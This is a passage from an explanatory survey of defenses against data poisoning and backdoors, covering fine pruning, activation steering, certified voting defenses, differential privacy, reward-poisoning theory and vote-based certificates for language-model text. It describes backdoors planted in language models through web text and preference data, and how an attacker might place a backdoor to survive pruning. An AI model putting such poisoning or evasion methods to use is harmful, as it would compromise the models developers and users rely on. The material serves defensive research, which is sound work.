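Fine Pruning is a defense that doesn't require knowing the trigger. It removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs, since a backdoor may be using them, and then fine-tunes the model to restore its accuracy. This should work against Lazarus, which puts its backdoor in such neurons, but an attacker who expected pruning could choose more active ones. Fine-tuning alone is less dependable, given Kurita and colleagues' results and the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted through web text, which survived several rounds of clean training.

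Harabor and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 language models without retraining them. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed list of numbers to a model's internal values as it runs. Numbers chosen with a published backdoor-detection method worked no better than random ones. Numbers calculated from the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger could simply avoid it. They also found that a defender who checks a repaired model only with multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to its written answers.

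### How researchers test these defenses

Most published defenses are for people in the same position as someone who has downloaded a model. In Abad and colleagues' review, nearly 60% of the defenses work only after training is over. The review found serious weaknesses in how researchers had tested them:

- More than 73% of the defenses were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and only about 20% on the much harder ImageNet.
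- Most tests used a simple, visible patch as the trigger.
- Researchers almost never tested against an attacker who knew about the defense.
- They rarely reported how much time or memory a defense needed, or what it did to a model without a backdoor.

Abad and colleagues then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks and 15 or 16 defenses (the paper gives both numbers). When the images were harder or the triggers less obvious, the defenses often did much worse than published results had suggested. All the experiments used image classifiers, so they don't show how well defenses work for language models. But they give users good reason to doubt a high detection rate measured on a single small dataset.

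### Limiting what an agent can do

Users can also reduce the harm from a backdoor they fail to find. For agents, Microsoft recommends granting only the permissions a task requires, running generated code in an isolated environment, restricting outgoing network traffic, and having a person approve high-impact actions such as running commands or changing permissions. If an agent works on a disposable copy of the user's files and can't contact unknown servers, a command to delete everything or send data to an attacker does little damage, whatever triggered it.

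These limits also make agents less useful. A programmer may need the agent to download software, and someone who has to approve dozens of commands an hour will probably stop reading them carefully. The limits don't help against privacy backdoors, which act during training, or against a model that quietly writes insecure code. The agent can write such code without doing anything forbidden, and the damage comes when someone runs the program outside the isolated environment.

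## Proven limits on what a few bad examples can do

A certified defense comes with a proof that if the attacker changes at most a stated number of training examples, the output can't change by more than a stated amount, whatever the attacker knows and however they choose the examples. Most defenses are instead supported by test results, which cover only the attacks that researchers thought to try.

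### Splitting the data and taking a vote

The best-known certified defense comes from Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*. It has three steps:

1. A fixed rule assigns each training example to one of k groups. For images, the rule adds up the pixel values, divides the sum by k and uses the remainder as the group number.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. To classify an input, all k models vote, and the class with the most votes wins.

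The rule that assigns each example to a group depends only on that example, so an attacker who adds an example can't move any other example to a different group. The new example affects one model and therefore at most one vote. Training also has to be repeatable, so the developer fixes the order of the examples and the random seed.

Suppose 250 models vote on a picture, 160 for "cat" and 90 for "dog". In the worst case, each poisoned example turns one vote for "cat" into a vote for "dog", which narrows the gap by two. After 34 changes the count is 126 to 124, and after 35 it is 125 to 125. The answer is therefore safe against 34 added or removed examples, or 35 if ties go to "cat". In general, the number is

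r = (n₁ − n₂ − t) / 2, rounded down

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it amounts to removing one example and adding another, possibly in a different group.

The developer can use this theorem even if the training data is already poisoned. If an attacker has added 34 or fewer examples, removing them would leave the answer at "cat". The theorem applies to each input separately, including inputs that contain a backdoor's trigger. It doesn't guarantee that "cat" is correct.

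### Accuracy and cost

Levine and Feizi report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the vote classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after a given number of changes. The last column of the table gives the number of changes at which certified accuracy is 50%.

| Dataset | Groups | Accuracy of the vote | Accuracy of a single model | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
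| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 1,200 | 95.9% | 77.0% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 3,000 | 93.4% | 49.5% | 509 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 50 | 70.2% | 56.4% | 9 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 250 | 55.7% | 35.2% | 5 |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 1,000 | 44.5% | 23.2% | None |
| German traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 73.9% | 20 |
| German traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 35.6% | 4 |

A vote among k models can never guarantee safety against more than k/2 changes, so large guarantees need many groups. But more groups leave less training data for each model. With 1,000 groups, each CIFAR-10 model trains on about 50 photos. MNIST's digits are much easier to learn from a few examples, so the vote tolerates a poison share of about 0.8% on MNIST and only 0.02% on CIFAR-10.

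Training takes fairly little compute because each model trains on only its share of the data. The 250 CIFAR-10 models took about 0.6 minutes each, or roughly two and a half hours in total on one GPU. Prediction is the larger computational burden, since all 250 models have to run on every input.

The same arithmetic makes a guarantee hard to get for a spam filter. Nelson and colleagues' dictionary attack added 101 messages to a training set of 10,000. To guarantee safety against that many additions, a developer would need to split the training set into at least 202 groups of about 50 messages each, and all 202 filters would have to agree.

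The guarantee is much stronger when the developer controls the inputs and an attacker can change only the labels. Because the images are trustworthy, every model can learn general visual features from all of them, and the developer only has to split the labels into groups. With 1,000 groups, this version of the defense was 89.0% accurate on CIFAR-10, and for half of the test images its prediction was guaranteed to stay correct with up to 392 labels changed.

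### Stronger guarantees from the same data

*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (Wang, Levine and Feizi, 2022) lets the groups overlap. The method cuts the data into smaller pieces, gives each piece to d models, and trains d times as many models. A poisoned example now reaches d models, but they make up the same fraction of all the voters as before. Some of them probably weren't voting for the leading class anyway, so poisoning them can't take votes away from it. This raised certified accuracy by up to 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but training took d times as much computation.

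Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues (2023), in *Run-Off Election*, found an improvement that takes less computation. Suppose 100 models vote for "cat", 80 for "dog", and the other 70 for various other animals. An ordinary vote leaves a gap of 20. In a run-off, each of those 70 models votes for whichever of "cat" and "dog" it scored higher. If 45 prefer "cat", the result is 145 to 105, and the attacker needs about 20 changes instead of about 10. The theorem also has to rule out attacks on the first round, such as eliminating "cat" or replacing "dog" with a class that is easier to promote. With 250 groups on CIFAR-10, training took about 3 hours, compared with 47.3 hours for overlapping groups with d = 16.

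Rezaei and colleagues also tried a version that used more compute. They trained 32 models on each of 50 groups, averaged the models' scores, and then held the run-off. This certified 47.6% of CIFAR-10 images against 20 changes, compared with 19.9% for overlapping groups with similar training compute. Most of the gain came from the averaging, which an anonymous reviewer had suggested. The run-off added at most 3.7 percentage points.

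All these methods assume that a single bad example can flip a model's vote, which is usually too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates how many labels an attacker would have to change to flip each model. Suppose ten models vote seven to three. Under the usual assumption, two changed labels could produce a tie. If flipping any of the models takes at least 40 changed labels, a tie takes at least 80. On CIFAR-10, ten groups analyzed this way tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels in the median case than 1,000 groups under the usual assumption. The result covers only changed labels, and the exact calculation applies to infinitely wide networks, an idealization of real ones.

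*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if accurate prediction takes at least n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate at most a number of poisoned ones proportional to N/n. The paper shows that, if the conjecture is true, splitting the data among several models and having them vote is within a constant factor of the best possible defense, provided each model learns as efficiently as possible. Developers would then gain most from models that need less data.

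*Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) applies the method to networks of linked items, where an attacker may alter both the labels and the links. On smaller datasets, the developer can use only about ten groups, which gives hardly any useful protection against even one poisoned label or link.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits influence by adding randomness to training. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if replacing one training example changes the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most exp(ε). Its original purpose was privacy, but Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, showed that it also limits poisoning. Changing k examples is the same as changing one example k times, so

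P(outcome with poison) ≤ exp(k × ε) × P(outcome without poison)

Suppose ε is 0.1, and training on clean data would produce the behavior the attacker wants 1% of the time. With 5 poisoned examples, the factor is exp(0.5) ≈ 1.65, so the probability can rise to at most 1.65%. With 50, the factor is exp(5) ≈ 148, which gives an upper bound of 148%. The bound is uninformative from 47 examples onward because it exceeds 100%. Applying the same inequality to the attack's failure guarantees a failure rate of at least about 0.7% with 50 poisoned examples, so the attack could still succeed up to about 99.3% of the time.

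With a larger ε, the bound stops limiting the attack at a smaller number of poisoned examples. From the same 1% starting point, this happens at 5 examples if ε is 1, and at a single example if ε is 8. For the bound to still limit an attack with 250 poisoned documents, the number in Souly and colleagues' pre-training attack, ε would have to be below about 0.018.

DP-SGD, the usual way to apply clipping and noise when training a network, satisfies a weaker definition that allows an extra small probability δ on top of the factor. Ma and colleagues show that a poisoning attack always has some chance of failing under the strict definition, but under the weaker one the theorem doesn't rule out complete success once the attacker has enough examples.

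Their attacks on small statistical models worked better with more poisoned examples. With ε at 0.1, changing 10 of 317 training points did little damage. The attacks generally did less damage than the theorem allows, either because differential privacy protects better than the theorem guarantees or because stronger attacks exist.

Researchers disagree about how useful differential privacy is in practice. *Does Differential Privacy Prevent Backdoor Attacks in Practice?* (2023) calls one version of the theoretical bound loose and cites earlier work that rejected differential privacy by itself as a defense against poisoning. *Amulet* (2025), by contrast, reports that DP-SGD with ε = 1 suppressed a backdoor in a language model with three billion weights, as long as the number of poisoned examples was small. Accuracy fell by up to 7.6 points from a baseline of 95.8%. With ε = 8 it fell by at most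 2.0 points, but the theorem provides almost no guarantee at that setting. *Amulet* also cites an analysis that attributes the benefit to clipping alone, and another study in which private models were sometimes easier to poison than ordinary ones. The evidence for protection against more than a handful of poisoned examples is therefore experimental, as it is for uncertified defenses.

The inequality also implies that if k poisoned examples multiply an outcome's probability by F, then ε must be at least ln(F)/k under the strict definition. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) uses poisoning attacks to check how private DP-SGD is in practice.

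### Bounds for filtered data

A developer who removes suspicious examples before training can also calculate a limit on the damage. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, bounded a classifier's overall loss, whereas a vote certifies its answer to one input. Their attacker knows the clean data and the filter, and adds examples that the filter will let through. For any weights w, the loss after the worst possible attack is at most about

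L_clean(w) + α × (the largest loss, at w, of any example that passes the filter)

where α is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. To find weights that make this limit as low as possible, an algorithm repeatedly picks the worst example the filter would accept and takes a gradient step that includes it. The examples it picks along the way also form an attack, which often comes close to the limit. If the two numbers are close, the developer knows that the limit isn't needlessly pessimistic.

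The limit is approximate because it assumes that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data, and that the filter doesn't discard clean examples that matter. It also applies only to simple classifiers whose loss has no local minimum worse than the global one.

Steinhardt and colleagues first assumed an ideal filter that knows the true center of each class and removes examples too far from it. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the error rate could not exceed 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s, or 10% for telling dogs from fish. The strongest attacks they found reached 4%. Movie reviews were much easier to attack, and poison equal to 3% of the clean data raised the error rate from 12% to 23%. Reviews contain thousands of words that have little to do with the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to do damage while staying close to the center.

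A real filter must estimate the centers from data that may already contain poison. At 5% poison, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify the two image datasets. At 30%, the attacker could shift the estimated centers so far that the filter accepted much worse examples, and the error rate on 1s and 7s reached 40%. A limit calculated for an ideal filter can therefore greatly understate the damage an attacker can do when the developer uses a real one.

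### Rewards that resist poisoning

Some learning problems resist poisoning even when the developer has no defense. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which ones do within a class called linear Markov decision processes. In these processes, an agent moves through a series of states, picks an action in each, and receives a reward. A list of numbers, called features, describes each combination of state and action. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the probability of each possible next state is also linear in them.

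The attacker alters the agent's rewards to try to make it follow a target policy (a rule for choosing an action in each state). The problem counts as attackable if the share of episodes in which the agent departs from this policy and the attacker's average alteration per episode both shrink toward zero.

To test whether a problem is attackable, Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues search for false reward weights that leave the rewards for the target actions unchanged but make each target action better than every alternative by some margin in every state the target policy visits. The problem is attackable if and only if the largest possible margin is above zero. The attacker then has to alter a reward only when the agent strays from the target policy, and an agent that learns well will stray less and less.

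The features of the available actions can prevent an attack from working. Suppose three actions have features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5), and the attacker wants the agent to choose the third. With reward weights a and b, the three rewards are a, b and (a + b)/2. An average is never higher than both of the numbers being averaged, so no choice of weights makes the third action the best. If the third action had a separate feature, the attacker could make the other two look worse without affecting it.

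The researchers tried the test on three simulated control tasks, including a running robot. These tasks aren't linear, so a network first had to learn features that made them approximately linear. Because this learning was partly random, the same task was attackable in some runs and resistant in others. The attacker got the intended behavior in 97% to 100% of the attackable versions and failed in 88% to 93% of the resistant ones. The test is therefore a good guide even when its strict conditions aren't met, but the proof doesn't cover the original tasks.

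It is even further from covering chatbot ratings, because this attacker can alter any reward the agent receives, while a chatbot user can rate only the answers they see. A chatbot's rewards also aren't a weighted sum of a few known features. Theorists are also working directly on preference tuning. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proposes versions of DPO that tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, including ones an attacker has chosen. Earlier methods for fixed preference datasets mostly dealt with random mistakes and shifts in the data.

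### Voting on text

Voting works for classifiers because they choose from a short list, but 500 language models that each wrote a paragraph might produce 500 different ones. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, February 2026) presented the first certificates for generated text that cover poisoned training data. The models vote on one token at a time, and all of them continue from the winning token, because a guarantee for the tenth token doesn't hold if the attacker can change the ninth. The guarantee for a whole passage is therefore limited by its least secure token.

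Guaranteeing that no token changes is often stricter than necessary. Poison that makes cleaning advice start with "To" instead of "You" is harmless, as long as it can't make the model recommend mixing bleach with ammonia. Ghitu and Wicker also calculate how many changes it would take to produce a particular harmful continuation. Suppose 300 of 500 models vote for one token, 200 for another, and none for the harmful one. Fifty changed votes could tie the first two, but the harmful token would need about 167 votes to tie with both.

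In their largest test, Ghitu and Wicker trained models to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and used each group to fine-tune a separate copy of a model with one billion weights. The copies then voted on which tool to call. For the median request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to change the result of the vote. This is almost the highest guarantee possible with 500 models, so they must have been nearly unanimous on at least half of the requests. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, up from 40% without fine-tuning.

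Training and setting up all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics processor. The obstacle was answering requests, which took 150 seconds each when the models ran one after another, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running them all in parallel would remove the delay but require far more hardware. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, because the models could share the earlier layers. However, it lowered accuracy to 54% and the median guarantee to 163 examples.

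The guarantees were much weaker for preference tuning with DPO, where Ghitu and Wicker used only 20 groups. With one changed example, the first token of the answer provably could not change for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine, this fell to 10% to 46%. They conclude that supervised fine-tuning is substantially more secure than DPO, but their main tests of the two also differed in the task and the number of groups, so I wouldn't rely much on the comparison.

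Calculating a separate guarantee for each prompt also overstates the attacker's power, because it assumes the attacker can pick a different set of nine examples for each one. When the attacker had to use the same nine examples for a batch of 100 prompts, they provably couldn't force the harmful first token on 93% to 99% of the prompts, compared with 26% to 55% under the separate guarantees.

Voting also helped against an attack far larger than the theorem covers. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data to inject subjects such as Tesla or immigration into a model's answers. The highest success rate was 48.9% against a single model and 5.7% against a vote among 20 models. Each model's training data was presumably still about 10% poisoned, but it contained only a twentieth as many poisoned examples, so the result fits the evidence that the number of poisoned examples often matters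 more than their share. A simpler explanation is that a token has to win a majority at each step, which suppresses anything the individual models produce less than half the time.

None of these guarantees covers pre-training. The voting models all start from the same base model, so a backdoor planted through web text would be in all of them, and they could all vote for the attacker's token. To prevent this, a developer would have to split the pre-training data too, and any guarantee against 250 planted documents would require at least 500 groups. Ten trillion tokens of training text would come to 20 billion per group. At the 20 tokens per weight that Souly and colleagues used, that is enough to train a model with one billion weights. A vote among 500 such models would be far less capable than the one large model it replaced.
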